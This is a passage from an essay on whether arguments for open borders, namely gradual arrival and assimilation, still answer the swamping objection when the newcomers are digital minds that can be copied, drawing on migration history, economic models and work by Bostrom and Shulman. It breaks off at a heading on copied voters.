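Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The survey had 67 participants, who had no past cases to learn from, so it is better evidence that informed people take very large numbers seriously than that any particular number is right.

None of these figures measures how many digital minds exist now. Companies already run many AI agents, but an agent that books flights or writes software need not have any experiences or interests of its own. Shiller calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now. His forecasts count systems by observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and he leaves open whether systems with those traits would be conscious. The hundreds of millions he forecasts could therefore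 include many systems to which a state owes nothing.

### Whether a hardware limit is enough

A limited supply of hardware caps the number of instances at any moment. If digital minds need a lot of it, the cap could protect incumbents for years. But this protection is much less dependable than a limited supply of people. Gallup can ask people whether they want to move, and most say no. We do not know k even to within a factor of a thousand, and operators have a reason to fill whatever hardware they can afford and then buy more.

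A government could make the cap more dependable by restricting how much hardware anyone may use for digital minds. But that would limit their number by law, and the reply was supposed to show that no such law is needed because few enough newcomers would come anyway.

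## The reply that newcomers will arrive gradually

A country that would struggle with ten million newcomers in one year might manage the same number over fifty. Someone who expects many migrants can therefore still support open borders, provided the migrants come slowly. The best-known argument that they would is from the Oxford economist Paul Collier, who himself thinks rich countries must control migration. In *Exodus* (2013), he explains why migration from a poor country to a rich one tends to start small and then speed up.

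### How migrants draw other migrants

Moving abroad is expensive and daunting for someone who knows nobody there. It becomes easier once people from the same country have settled and can pass on news of jobs, offer a bed and speak the same language. Collier calls this settled community a diaspora and argues that the bigger it is, the easier it is for the next person to move. Bryan Caplan calls the process "diaspora dynamics".

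In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Collier says the rate of migration depends on three things: the income gap between the two countries, the level of income in the poorer one, and the size of the diaspora. Their effects multiply rather than add, so migration is only a trickle if either the gap or the diaspora is small, even when the other is large.

An invented example shows how slowly migration can begin. Suppose that every hundred settled migrants draw ten more each year. A diaspora of 1,000 gains 100 people in its first year, which few outsiders would notice. It reaches 100,000 after 48 years, and by then it is gaining 10,000 a year. If a narrower income gap halves the growth rate, reaching 100,000 takes 94 years.

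Nothing in the example stops the growth. Collier says that migration stops accelerating only when the diaspora stops growing, and since each arrival adds to the diaspora, something else must shrink it. *Paul Collier's Exodus and the risks of migrant diasporas*, on the advocates' website Open Borders: The Case, explains that migration in his model has no natural equilibrium without controls. Gunningham (2014), in *Exodus*, reports that Collier told a London audience that uncontrolled migration would empty poor countries.

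Caplan accepts the model but draws the opposite conclusion. In Bet On It's *Diasporas, Swamping, and Open Borders Abolitionism*, he argues that the need for a diaspora slows migration. If income gaps alone drove it, any country that opened its borders would soon receive hundreds of millions of people. Instead, a few adventurous Sudanese go first, their letters home attract a second wave, and the second wave encourages a third. Most of Sudan may leave eventually, but the process takes decades, which gives American businesses time to prepare for their new customers and workers.

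A reviewer for LSE described the model in Collier's book as simple and theoretical, and found few new empirical results in the book. Testing the model requires a real case in which a border opened and stayed open, and Caplan thinks he has one.

### Puerto Rico after 1904

The United States took Puerto Rico from Spain in 1898. In 1904 the Supreme Court ruled that Puerto Ricans could enter the rest of the country freely, which Caplan calls "open borders by judicial fiat". The table compares the number of island-born people on the mainland with the island's population. The mainland figures come from a 1960 census report reproduced in Social Explorer's *Puerto Ricans in the United States*, and the island figures come from Hatfield and Passel (2026), in *Key findings about Puerto Rico*.

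| Year | Island-born people on the mainland | Population of the island | First as a percentage of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1,513 | 1.12 million | 0.1 |
| 1920 | 11,811 | 1.30 million | 0.9 |
| 1930 | 52,774 | 1.54 million | 3.4 |
| 1940 | 69,967 | 1.87 million | 3.7 |
| 1950 | 226,110 | 2.21 million | 10.2 |
| 1960 | 615,384 | 2.35 million | 26.2 |

Six years after the ruling, only about 1,500 Puerto Ricans lived on the mainland. Over the next half-century their number doubled every 5.8 years on average. The mainland community, including children and grandchildren born there, reached 2 million by 1980 (Cohn, Patten and Lopez 2014, *Puerto Ricans on the U.S. Mainland*) and 6.1 million by 2024, compared with 3.2 million people on the island now. It overtook the island's population in the decade after 2000, roughly a century after the border opened. Caplan and Naik say this had happened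 by 2000, which is slightly too early. Pew Research Center counted 3.4 million Puerto Ricans on the mainland that year (*Puerto Rican population in the U.S., 2000-2021*), when the island had 3.8 million people.

Where Puerto Ricans settled also fits the model. Florida is warmer than New York and much more like Puerto Rico, but in 1950 only 4,040 Puerto Ricans lived there, compared with about a quarter of a million in New York. Caplan infers that people went where other Puerto Ricans already were. Florida has since overtaken New York, with 1.3 million Puerto Ricans to New York's 995,000.

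But the slow start has other possible explanations. Lehman College's *Puerto Rican Migration Before World War II* attributes it to the weakness of the island's towns, which supplied most of the early migrants, and to the long industrial crisis between the wars. In the worst years of the Depression, more people went back than came. *Migrating to a New Land*, a Library of Congress history, says few islanders could afford the boat fare. It puts the peak at more than 69,000 arrivals in 1953. The diaspora mattered too, since the Lehman College history also says that New York communities founded before the war attracted the migrants of the 1950s. We can't tell from one island how much of the delay came from the lack of a diaspora and how much from poverty and bad timing.

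A migrant today would not face the same delay. Caplan expects open borders to work faster now because travel has become far cheaper since 1904 and wage gaps between rich and poor countries have grown. He and Naik add that some diasporas already exist. More than half of the foreign-born population of the United States in 2010 came from Latin America, so they predict that immigration would rise quickly from there and start slowly only from places such as Africa. They think the population of the United States could easily double "in a matter of decades".

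Commenting on Caplan's post, Nathan Smith of Open Borders doubted that Puerto Rico's experience was reassuring. He asked whether the same experience on a world scale would itself be swamping once diaspora dynamics peaked. He suggested taking the migration of the 1950s as a share of Puerto Rico's population and applying that share to the world. The number of island-born people on the mainland grew by about 389,000 in that decade, or 17.6 per cent of the island's 1950 population. The same share of today's world population of 8.2 billion would be over 1.4 billion people in ten years.

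That figure is too high as a forecast because it includes people who already live in rich countries, but Smith's point does not depend on an exact number. A slow start postpones a large migration without making it smaller. Smith is "all in favor of swamping" and finds it comforting that markets would have some time to prepare, but this is less comforting to someone who fears what happens at the peak.

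### When migrants came all at once

Some migrations have begun suddenly. In 1980 Cuba let people leave from the port of Mariel, and boatloads of them landed in Miami. In 1962, as Algeria became independent, European settlers (the Pieds-Noirs) and Algerians who had served France (the Harkis) fled to Marseille. In 2004, when eight East European countries joined the European Union, Ireland let their citizens come and work straight away.

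The Irish case is the hardest to reconcile with Collier's model. A reader replying to Caplan on Econlib wrote that hundreds of thousands of Poles had moved to Britain and Ireland after 2004, although Ireland had very few Poles before. He suggested that cheap flights, good English and plentiful jobs had made up for the missing diaspora. He added that Ireland's census found no Orthodox Christians in 1981, 358 in 1991 and 45,223 in 2011.

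The political scientist Joel Fetzer studied all three cities in a 2015 book, which he summarises in *Open Borders and International Migration Policy* for Open Borders: The Case. He used the method of the economist David Card's 1990 article on Miami, which found no significant immediate effect on the wages or employment of existing residents. The economist George Borjas later disputed that result for the least educated workers. Fetzer found no significant effect on native employment in Marseille or Dublin either, and wages seemed to rise in Marseille and in Irish construction. City finances and school test scores did not suffer in any of the three cities.

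The effects on housing and crime were worse. Miami's homes became more crowded and Marseille's rents rose, though the crowding eased as the authorities built more flats. Burglary increased in all three cities, and murder also increased in Miami, which Fetzer links to Cuba's deliberate release of violent criminals. Miami was the only city where the arrivals led to ethnic voting and racial violence. Fetzer attributes this to the local press and politicians, who blamed the newcomers for economic troubles, while leaders in Marseille and Dublin welcomed theirs fairly early.

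So a city can take in a sudden wave without disaster, and defenders of open borders do not depend entirely on newcomers arriving gradually. But these waves were small compared with those objectors fear. Card put the Cuban arrivals at about 7 per cent of Miami's workforce. Poles, the largest group to reach Ireland, were under 3 per cent of its population at the 2011 census. The arrivals from Algeria made up less than 2 per cent of France's workforce, though their share was larger in Marseille. Fetzer accepts that estimating the effects of truly massive migration means going beyond the historical data.

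Smith later reported that colleagues at Open Borders expected migration under open borders to come in bursts, caused by wars, economic slumps or natural disasters. The war in Syria had by then driven out over 4 million people, almost a fifth of the country's population. Smith thought bursts were at least as likely as a steady flow. If he is right, migration would be gradual only as an average over many decades, and that average would be a poor guide to how many people arrive in the worst year.

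### What a slow arrival gives a society

Gradual arrival gives builders, employers and schools time to catch up. It also helps voters. If migrants arrive over decades, rather than within months as they did in Miami in 1980, voters can see how the first million fare before the tenth million come, and can change the law if they dislike the result.

A steady flow also limits the share of newcomers in a population, as one post on Open Borders: The Case shows with a model. In the model, a country of 100 million takes in 5 million immigrants a year, all aged 25, who live to about 80 and have just enough children to replace themselves. The immigrant share peaks just below 40 per cent and then falls, although simple addition suggests that natives will be a minority after 21 years. The share stays lower because the immigrants' children grow up in the country and count as natives, and because after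 half a century the earliest immigrants start to die and new ones merely replace them. The total population still grows more than twelvefold in a century. To make immigrants a majority, even briefly, the country would have to admit 18 million a year.

The result depends heavily on who counts as a newcomer. If the immigrants' children count too, 1.25 million arrivals a year are enough for a majority. The result also depends on a steady flow, and the post concedes that accelerating immigration, which Collier's model predicts, would produce a larger share.

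### Copying is fast, building is slower

The gradual-arrival reply relies on the facts that each human migrant has to make a costly journey and that the journey is hard until others have gone first.

Digital minds can multiply without a diaspora. Earlier instances don't have to persuade later ones to come, and an operator who has one working template knows that its copies can do the same work. Something like Collier's process may still operate through money, because instances that earn more than they cost can pay for hardware to run others. But the first million instances could all start without this feedback, on hardware that already exists.

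Copying a digital mind to a million machines might take only hours. Suppose its template takes up ten terabytes and travels between machines at ten gigabytes a second, so one transfer takes about 17 minutes. Every machine that has the file can send it to another, so the number of machines holding it doubles with each round and reaches a million after twenty rounds, in under six hours. These figures are guesses, but even if each transfer took ten times as long, the copying would take less than three days.

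The operator also does not need to wait for new chips, because it can switch existing ones from other work. If each instance needed one H100-equivalent, a company with OpenAI's 2025 hardware could stop running chatbots and add more than a million residents over a weekend.

After that, growth depends on building hardware. Chips take months to make, and data centres and power stations often take years to build. Shulman and Bostrom expect rapid building but don't say how long it would take. They also allow that the first digital minds of a given ability may be so expensive that only a few can run, in which case their number would start small.

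The number of digital minds will therefore most likely jump as operators fill the hardware they have, then grow only as fast as more hardware can be built. Unlike a human population, it could later double within days, without any new chips, if a programmer found a way to run the same mind on half the hardware.

### Thirteen doublings

Suppose the jump produces a million digital minds and their number then doubles at regular intervals. To match 8.2 billion humans, their number must grow 8,200-fold, which takes about 13 doublings (2¹³ = 8,192). If each doubling takes time *d*, they match the human population after about 13*d*.

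| Time per doubling | Where the figure comes from | Time from 1 million to 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 years | Island-born Puerto Ricans on the mainland, 1910–60 | 75 years |
| 8.7 months | Recent growth in the world's AI computing capacity (2.6-fold a year) | 9.4 years |
| 6 months | Assumption | 6.5 years |
| 1 month | Assumption | 13 months |

A doubling time of six months is not an extreme assumption, since Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which implies a doubling every five and a half months. A doubling time of one month would require building factories and power stations far faster than anyone does now, so it is better to treat that row as a test of the argument than as a forecast. All four rows assume that growth continues without a pause and that digital minds get the new hardware.

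The wait is shorter if the starting number is larger. All the AI chips of 2025 could run 16 million instances at one chip each, and from there only nine doublings are needed. At six months per doubling, that takes four and a half years.

The Puerto Rican and digital patterns both start slowly and then reach large numbers, but the digital one leaves incumbents much less time. If digital minds doubled every six months, they would be about 6 per cent of the combined population two years before they equalled humans in number, 20 per cent one year before, and a third six months before. If newcomers doubled at the Puerto Rican rate, going from 6 per cent to half would take 23 years, long enough for a child born at the start to reach voting age.

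Political institutions would not speed up to match this growth. In a country that votes every four years, the number of digital minds could double eight times between elections, from one million to 256 million. A law written for a million digital minds might be useless by the time it took effect.

Some of the adjustment would be easier than with human migrants. Instances need no schools or flats, and the hardware built to run them is in effect their housing. But human workers whose wages fell would take as long to retrain as they do now, and voters would take as long to make up their minds.

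The model of steady immigration offers little reassurance about digital minds. In that model, newcomers stay below half of the population because immigrants die and their children grow up as natives. But operators can replace every instance they delete, and a copy does not grow up in the country.

### Whose five years?

States already delay the political effect of immigration by making newcomers wait for citizenship. Caplan and Naik note that legal residents of the United States must wait five years to apply, and that Sweden also requires five years. Even if a million people arrived in one day, they could not vote for five years.

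The residence rule assumes that everyone experiences a year as the same length of time, which would not be true of digital minds that ran at high speed. If the rule counts a mind's own time, one that runs a thousand times faster than a human could meet the five-year requirement about 1.8 days after it arrives.

There is an argument for counting the digital mind's subjective time. Shulman and Bostrom hold that when a digital mind lives through thousands of years in one calendar year, subjective time is the right measure of how much it gains from living longer. If calendar time counts instead, the mind must wait 5,000 subjective years before it can apply, which is longer than any human state has lasted.

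Whether a waiting period should be measured in calendar time or in the time a newcomer experiences may depend on its purpose. If it is meant to let newcomers learn the language and the laws, experienced time seems the better measure, although a mind that learns by talking to humans has to wait for their replies. If it is meant to let incumbents get used to the newcomers, it has to be measured in calendar time, because incumbents live at human speed. A state could require both, say five calendar years and a certain amount of experience. The experience requirement would also stop an operator from loading an instance, pausing it for five years and presenting it as a long-standing resident.

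A calendar rule requiring five years of residence would hold back far more digital voters than human ones, but each would wait the same five years. When a population doubles every 5.8 years, more than half of its members have been present for five years. When it doubles every six months, only about one in a thousand have, or 8 million of 8.2 billion digital residents. Five years later, all 8.2 billion could qualify if their operators had kept them running. If operators instead replaced their instances with newer editions every few months, almost none would be eligible, however long digital minds had been there.

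Copying also makes a waiting period harder to apply. Suppose an instance completes its five years and its operator then makes a million copies, each of which remembers living in the country for that time. If copies inherit the completed waiting period, one qualified resident can become a million in an afternoon. Making each copy wait another five years avoids this, but the copies' ignorance of the country can't be the reason, since they know it as well as the instance that qualified.

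### A rate that someone would have to impose

Caplan predicts that migration will start slowly without any law to slow it, and the prediction has some support from Puerto Rico, though less from Ireland. There is no similar reason to expect digital minds to arrive slowly at first once hardware is plentiful and copies of a template can earn enough to cover their running costs. A society that wanted them to arrive gradually would have to set a yearly quota on the number of minds that operators may start, and defenders of open borders set out to avoid quotas.

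They might answer that a temporary limit is different. Some advocates accept a phased opening, which Open Borders: The Case describes as a way to ease fears of swamping. Fetzer commends economist Julian Simon's proposal to raise immigration in large steps, at most doubling the number of entrants each time, unless harmful effects appear. The limit would rise until it no longer kept anyone out, and the border would then be open.

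Caplan dislikes even a gradual opening of borders. He told The Atlantic that a "go-slow attitude seems rather callous" to someone in abject poverty in Haiti. He and Naik also argue that the same caution would have been a reason to end American slavery slowly, since nobody in 1860 could predict the effects of freeing millions of people at once.

That complaint is weaker against a phase-in for copies, because a copy that does not exist yet cannot be kept waiting. It still applies to instances already running abroad and to existing minds that want to copy themselves.

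The harder problem is how a phase-in for copies would end. With human migrants, a government can expect each step to reduce the remaining demand, because the people who most want to move will have moved. Eventually fewer people apply than the limit allows, and lifting it changes little. Limiting the number of copies doesn't reduce demand in this way. If the supply of hardware keeps growing during the phase-in, operators will be able to start more instances on the day it ends than on the day it began, so lifting the limit will cause a larger jump than allowing unlimited copying at the start would have.

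Simon's steps would not prevent this either. If a state let operators start a million instances in the first year and doubled the allowance every year, the total would reach about 8.2 billion after 13 years. Only his proviso about harmful effects could stop the growth sooner, and a state that invoked it would be returning to a standing limit.

A phase-in could still help if the state used the time to change whatever made large numbers dangerous, such as an equally divided basic income. The state could then lift the limit safely, even though the number of newcomers would jump, because incumbents' losses would no longer depend on how many came.

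## The reply that newcomers will assimilate

Even a sudden and very large arrival of newcomers would change a culture or an election much less if they soon came to speak, behave and vote much as incumbents do. Caplan used this argument in 2015, after sharing a panel with Mark Krikorian, who runs the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that wants less immigration. Krikorian doubted that the institutions of rich countries would stay strong if billions of people moved there. Caplan replied that new immigrants are too busy building their own lives to remake a country's institutions, and that their children grow up taking those institutions for granted. He thought that immigrants who had been subjects of Russian tsars and German kaisers had left no visible mark on American institutions.

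Caplan accepted that the fear would be reasonable if "billions came overnight". But he thought the United States could take a billion immigrants over a century, especially as hundreds of millions of foreigners are "pre-assimilated already". Given enough hardware, copying could bring in digital minds almost overnight. But a copy could also be pre-assimilated more thoroughly than any foreigner, if the people who made its template chose what it knows and values.

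### How fast immigrants come to resemble natives

Critics of open borders expect assimilation to slow as the number of immigrants rises. Open Borders' *Assimilation problems* describes their concern that immigrants who can live mostly among people from their own country have less need to learn the local language and may keep their old loyalties and political values.

Culture is hard to measure because censuses don't record things like accents or cooking. In *Do Immigrants Assimilate More Slowly Today than in the Past?*, Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson (2020) instead used the names that immigrants give their children. They scored each first name from 0 to 100 by how common it was among foreign-born people relative to natives. A name equally common in both groups scores 50, and one twice as common among the foreign-born scores 67. They then compared the names of siblings, so that lasting differences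 between families could not explain the result.

As immigrant mothers spent more time in the country, they gave their newborn children less foreign names. Immigrants closed about half of the naming gap with natives in 20 years, both in the 1920 census and in Californian births between 1989 and 2015. Immigrants from poorer countries started with more foreign names but were among the fastest to change. The Californian records do not show when a mother arrived, so the researchers used her age as a stand-in. Names are also only one sign of assimilation, and a family can choose less foreign names without changing its political views.

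The better evidence on political assimilation is about immigrants' children. Abramitzky and his co-authors cite research finding that these children's political preferences are close to those of natives' children, with only minor differences linked to their parents' country of origin.

The evidence on earnings is more mixed. In *A Nation of Immigrants* (2014), the same three economists followed 21,000 natives and European immigrants through the American censuses of 1900, 1910 and 1920, when the border was still open to Europeans. From the start, the average immigrant who stayed held a job that paid about as well as a native's. National groups that started behind natives mostly stayed behind, and so did their children. Earlier studies had concluded that immigrants began far behind and caught up, but they compared recent and long-settled immigrants in a single census. This overstated the catching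 up, because the recent arrivals were less skilled than earlier ones had been and many of the least successful immigrants had gone home.

A later and more encouraging study, *Intergenerational Mobility of Immigrants in the United States over Two Centuries* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2021), used millions of father-son pairs and found that the children of immigrants from nearly every country were more upwardly mobile than the children of natives. This is consistent with the earlier result, since a group can climb faster than natives and still be behind them a generation later. Together, the studies support Caplan's claim that immigrants and their children assimilate, though the process takes decades and is faster in some respects than in others.

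### Whether immigrants change the institutions they join

The economist Garett Jones argues in *The Culture Transplant* (2022) that assimilation is far from complete. In his view, migrants bring attitudes from home, such as how much to trust strangers, and pass many of them on to their descendants, which makes the countries they settle in more like the ones they left. If poor countries are poor partly because of such attitudes, open borders could damage the economies that migrants hope to join.

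Clemens and Pritchett (2016), in *The New Economic Case for Migration Restrictions*, had already examined research of this kind. They accept that some attitudes, including answers to survey questions about trust, take several generations to converge, and that people in rich countries tend to earn less if their ancestors came from poor ones. But they doubt that culture explains the lower earnings. African Americans and Native Americans may have low incomes because American institutions took land, property and education from their ancestors. Other researchers also failed to reproduce a well-known finding, that trust persists across four generations of American immigrants, when they used different rounds of the same survey.

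A more direct test is to see what happened to institutions after a mass migration. Most countries select their immigrants, so a critic can say that their experience is weak evidence about open borders, as the economist Benjamin Powell acknowledged in Reason. Israel is a partial exception because its Law of Return admits any Jew. Soviet immigrants, whose effect on wages Caplan and Naik discuss, raised Israel's population by 20 per cent during the 1990s. They came from a communist country, so if immigrants bring their home country's institutions with them, Israel's economy should have become less free.

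Powell, Clark and Nowrasteh (2017), in *Does mass immigration destroy institutions?*, found that Israel's economic institutions improved substantially. They used synthetic control, a method that combines other countries into an artificial Israel resembling the real one before the migration, and then measures how far the two diverge. They concluded that Israel's institutions would probably have improved less without the immigrants. The chapter *Israel* in Nowrasteh and Powell's book *Wretched Refuse?* (2020) reports the same result. *How Mass Immigration Affects Countries with Weak Economic Institutions* describes a similar improvement in Jordan after 1990–91, when it received refugees from the First Gulf War equal to 10 per cent of its population.

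This is good evidence against the claim that large numbers of immigrants from badly governed countries must ruin institutions. But Israel was founded for Jews and wanted these immigrants to come. A Muslim or Hindu migration of the same size might have gone differently. According to the Cato Institute's summary, *Does Mass Immigration Destroy Institutions?*, the improvement came mainly through the immigrants' participation in politics. That can reassure people who fear for the quality of institutions, but it may not reassure those who think incumbents are entitled to decide their own future, because newcomers' votes changed the country, even if for the better.

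Two critics objected to Nowrasteh and Powell's argument in a debate summarised by Cato Unbound. Peter Skerry pointed out that both cases were single waves, whereas immigration to the United States has continued since 1965. Eric Kaufmann argued that a state should admit immigrants only as fast as they can assimilate. Both objections would apply to digital minds, since operators could start them quickly and keep starting more.

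### When migration lowers productivity

Clemens and Pritchett model Kaufmann's concern about pace. They ask how much migration would maximise world output if immigrants from poor countries bring some of those countries' low productivity with them. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that measured inputs such as labour and capital do not explain. They doubt that migrants bring much low productivity with them. No one expects a host country to lose its knowledge of steelmaking because immigrants come from a country without steelworks. But they grant the assumption to see what follows.

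The answer depends mainly on three quantities:

- Transmission (τ) is the share of the productivity gap between the two countries that each migrant brings along.
- Assimilation (a) is the share of unassimilated migrants who become as productive as natives each year.
- Congestion (c) measures how much worse the effect gets as unassimilated migrants become a larger part of the workforce.

If each year's arrivals equal a fraction m of the workforce, unassimilated migrants eventually make up about m/a of it. Call this fraction φ. Productivity in the rich country then falls from A to

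Ã = A − (A − B) × τφ / (1 − cφ),

where B is productivity in the poor country.

To estimate transmission, Clemens and Pritchett compared immigrants' earnings five years after arrival with those of similar American-born workers. Immigrants from Bangladesh earned 45.6 per cent less. Productivity in Bangladesh is 91.8 per cent lower than in the United States, so the immigrants brought about half of that gap with them (0.456/0.918 ≈ 0.5). Across nine countries, transmission ranged from 0.16 to 0.50, and assimilation ranged from 2.6 to 12.8 per cent a year.

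To estimate congestion, they compared average earnings in 1,185 areas of the United States. Earnings rose slightly as the immigrant share increased to about 30 per cent, then declined. Areas that were 70 per cent immigrant earned about 10 per cent less than areas with very few immigrants. They took 0.5 as a cautious upper limit for c.

If all immigrants were like the Bangladeshi workers, who assimilated at 5.25 per cent a year, and came at the present rate of about 0.3 per cent of the population a year, unassimilated migrants would make up about 5.7 per cent of the workforce. With c at 0.5, productivity would fall by about 2.7 per cent. Relative to their wages, the migrants would gain far more than that. With Clemens and Pritchett's other values, the rate that maximises world output is about 4 per cent a year, about thirteen times the present rate. For all nine countries, the best rate is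 at least several times the present one.

They still do not argue for open borders. They think that migration could do more harm than good at some volume and speed, but that present migration is far below that level. The published version of the paper, *The New Economic Case for Migration Restrictions* (2019), also favours looser limits rather than no limits.

The model measures transmission and assimilation by what immigrants earn, and this weakness matters for the swamping objection. *Economic Freedom and Mass Migration* points out that earnings may reveal little if immigrants do their damage by weakening institutions, because that would lower everyone's productivity. Clemens and Pritchett also admit that comparing local areas would not detect the harm if immigrants helped elect incompetent national politicians.

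They add that history contains much larger migrations than any now expected. Australia's population grew from 334,000 in 1820 to 24 million in 2015, mostly through immigration, and the country is now among the most productive in the world. But most of those 334,000 people were Aboriginal, and the settlers brought British institutions and took the land rather than assimilating into Aboriginal society. So a country can grow seventyfold and become rich while its original inhabitants lose almost everything the swamping objection is meant to protect.

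### What a copy inherits

Every human immigrant has to learn a new society for herself, no matter how well earlier immigrants know it, whereas a copy of a digital mind starts with everything its template has learned.

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much this matters. Let N be the number of newcomers and U the number who have not yet assimilated. Newcomers increase at a continuous rate g, and a fraction a of the unassimilated ones assimilate each year. If all newcomers arrive unassimilated, as Caplan's first generation did, then

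dU/dt = gN − aU,

and the unassimilated share of newcomers, U/N, settles at g/(g + a). The table uses a = 0.05, close to Clemens and Pritchett's figure for Bangladesh.

| Growth in the number of newcomers | g | Unassimilated share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent a year | 0.03 | 37.5% |
| Doubling every 5.8 years, like island-born Puerto Ricans on the mainland | 0.12 | 70.5% |
| Doubling every six months | 1.39 | 96.5% |

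As with the five-year wait for citizenship, very fast growth means that almost all newcomers have only just arrived, so a higher rate of assimilation makes little difference. Even at 12.8 per cent a year, the highest rate that Clemens and Pritchett found, 92 per cent of a population that doubled every six months would be unassimilated. Critics who expect assimilation to slow as numbers rise would put the share higher still.

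Now suppose that operators copy running instances, and that each copy inherits whatever its original has learned. Assimilated instances then produce assimilated copies. If operators copy both kinds equally often,

dU/dt = (g − a)U,

and the unassimilated share falls in proportion to e^(−at). The growth rate has dropped out. If nobody is assimilated at the start and a = 0.05, the share falls to half after 14 years, whether the population doubles every six months or every six years.

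But fourteen years is a long time for a population that grows so fast. If digital minds doubled every six months, 72 per cent of them, or about 5.9 billion, would still be unassimilated when they matched the human population in number.

It would be much quicker to assimilate the template before anyone copied it. The unassimilated share would then stay at zero however many copies operators made. Someone could spend ten years teaching a single mind the language, laws and customs of Portugal, then start ten million instances that knew them equally well. No country can do this with human immigrants, so on this point the reply is potentially stronger for copies than for the people it was designed for.

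The outcome would depend on which template the operators used. If they kept starting instances from the original, untaught one, the first equation would apply again, even if earlier copies had since assimilated. A well-taught template would also go out of date, so operators would need to keep updating it. Children grow up in the society as it is now, whereas a new copy made from a thirty-year-old template would start with the slang and politics of thirty years earlier.

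Pre-assimilation would also remove a danger that doesn't show up in the human evidence. Clemens and Pritchett imagine two countries of a hundred people each, one where people drive on the right and one where they drive on the left. Every year five people move in each direction. After twenty years the two populations have changed places, but the first country probably still drives on the right, because each year's arrivals were outnumbered and had to fit in. If two hundred left-hand drivers arrived on the same day, the hundred incumbents would have good reason to switch. They would have no such reason if the arrivals were two hundred copies of a mind that already drove on the right.

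In Clemens and Pritchett's model, a template as productive as local workers has a transmission rate of zero, so the formula shows no loss of productivity however many instances there are. But this result tells us even less about the politics of digital minds than about the politics of human immigrants, because a digital mind that is an excellent accountant might still want a different constitution.

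### What today's models can tell us

Whether or not today's language models are digital minds, companies already train them and run many copies of each, so we can ask how closely the models' political values match those of human populations.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the preferences of larger models were fairly consistent. On policy questions, models from different companies clustered together on the left in a comparison with simulated American politicians. The researchers then retrained one model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, including in situations that were not in its training data. This suggests that developers can move a model's expressed values towards those of a chosen public.

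*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gives reason to doubt such measurements. They tested the surveys used to compare models with human cultures. Changing a question's format could change a model's answer. A model that agreed with a culture on some issues did not reliably agree with it on others, and models asked to take a particular culture's view did so erratically. A developer could therefore use one questionnaire to show that a template matched Portuguese opinion, and a critic could use another to show that it did not.

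Neither study shows how digital minds would behave as members of a society. A language model can answer a survey question as a Portuguese person would, without wanting anything. A being with moral status would have interests, and these could differ from human interests even if it shared human values. Human immigrants have bodies, and most have families, so they need hospitals and schools as natives do, whereas digital minds would need cheap electricity and protection from deletion.

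Assimilation might even intensify the conflict, because a template that had fully absorbed a democratic culture would believe in equal rights and would probably think it deserved them.

### Who decides what the newcomers value

Nobody designs an immigrant's values, but somebody, often a company with a product to sell, would have to choose or at least accept the values of a template. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run would override the values of existing governments and voters. They would rather create minds whose preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population, and they think this matters more for minds that will have more power or higher moral status.

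Bostrom and Shulman do not think it generally wrong to give AIs particular motivations, though some ways of doing it may be wrong. In their earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom compare this with raising children. Every culture teaches its children to respect certain norms and institutions, and few people object to this in general. Many more would object if parents used genetic engineering to give a child the same attitudes before birth, even if the procedure was safe and available to everyone. A child can argue with what her parents teach her, but genetic engineering bypasses her mind and will.

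They suggest two reasons why the objection may be weaker for digital minds. First, a human child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, whereas a programmer has to train a digital mind towards some goal. There may therefore be no neutral option, and it seems reasonable to choose values with better consequences. Second, a child engineered to please her parents might have deeper wishes that conflicted with that aim, and suffer as a result. A digital mind might be more unified, or its makers might give it a mild respect for human interests that left it free to pursue other goals.

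The first reason does not cover every digital mind. A brain emulation has a natural starting point, the character of the person whose brain was scanned. Editing that character until it supported the government would look more like brainwashing than education. Even where a programmer must choose some values, that does not make every choice acceptable, just as having to choose what language to speak to a baby does not entitle parents to raise the child to be their servant.

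Bostrom and Shulman recognise this danger. They say that informed consent may not protect even very capable AIs if someone has engineered the consent, or if one unusually compliant individual can be copied into "an enormous exploited underclass". They also oppose creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created. So a newcomer's agreement with its hosts is not enough to show that they are treating it well, because that also depends on how its life goes.

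It also matters whether the mind already exists. Most defenders of open borders would be appalled if a state made human immigrants take a drug to instil patriotism. The same objection applies if a state insists on rewriting the values of an instance already running abroad before letting it in. But a state that chooses which of two templates to run for the first time does not alter an existing mind. Choosing newcomers' values is the easiest way to guarantee assimilation, but a state can avoid this objection only when it is creating the newcomers.

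Shulman and Bostrom go further and suggest that a large majority of digital minds could make humans safer if those minds had good lives, wanted to uphold human rights and property, and designed their successors to want the same. This is the opposite of what the swamping objection predicts, but the designers of the first generation would have to get a great deal right. A majority built to defend today's institutions might keep defending them after humans wanted different ones. In their later paper, Shulman and Bostrom advise against making too many permanent choices early.

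### A shared culture with opposing parties

Even if incumbents agreed that newcomers should share the local culture, they would still disagree about politics. Suppose that two parties in a country both accept the constitution and speak the same language, but disagree about taxes. Each could commission a template that passed any test of assimilation and also supported its own tax policy. A shared culture would not stop either party from running a million copies, which could swing elections if they were allowed to vote. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

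Assimilation keeps human immigrants from swamping elections because their children end up divided in much the same way as everyone else. Copies of one template, however, all start with the same opinions. Making the template more typical would not help, because if a country were split 52 to 48 over a tax, a million copies of its most average citizen would all begin on the same side. To preserve the balance, the state would need many templates, with opinions in the same proportions as in its human population, and would have to make sure that none of them multiplied faster than the others.

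If a political culture includes rules of fair play, a digital mind that has learned them well might refuse to be copied for a party's advantage, as many people would refuse to sell their votes. But a party could look for a mind willing to be copied, and one operator with enough hardware could then make enough copies to outnumber everyone who played fair.

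## Equal votes when a voter can be copied

Democracies let people have as many children as they like and give every adult citizen an equal vote. These two rules are compatible because a child takes about eighteen years to become a voter and no parent can raise a million children. Neither limit applies to a mind that an operator can copy a million times in a day.

### The Copy or Vote Paradox

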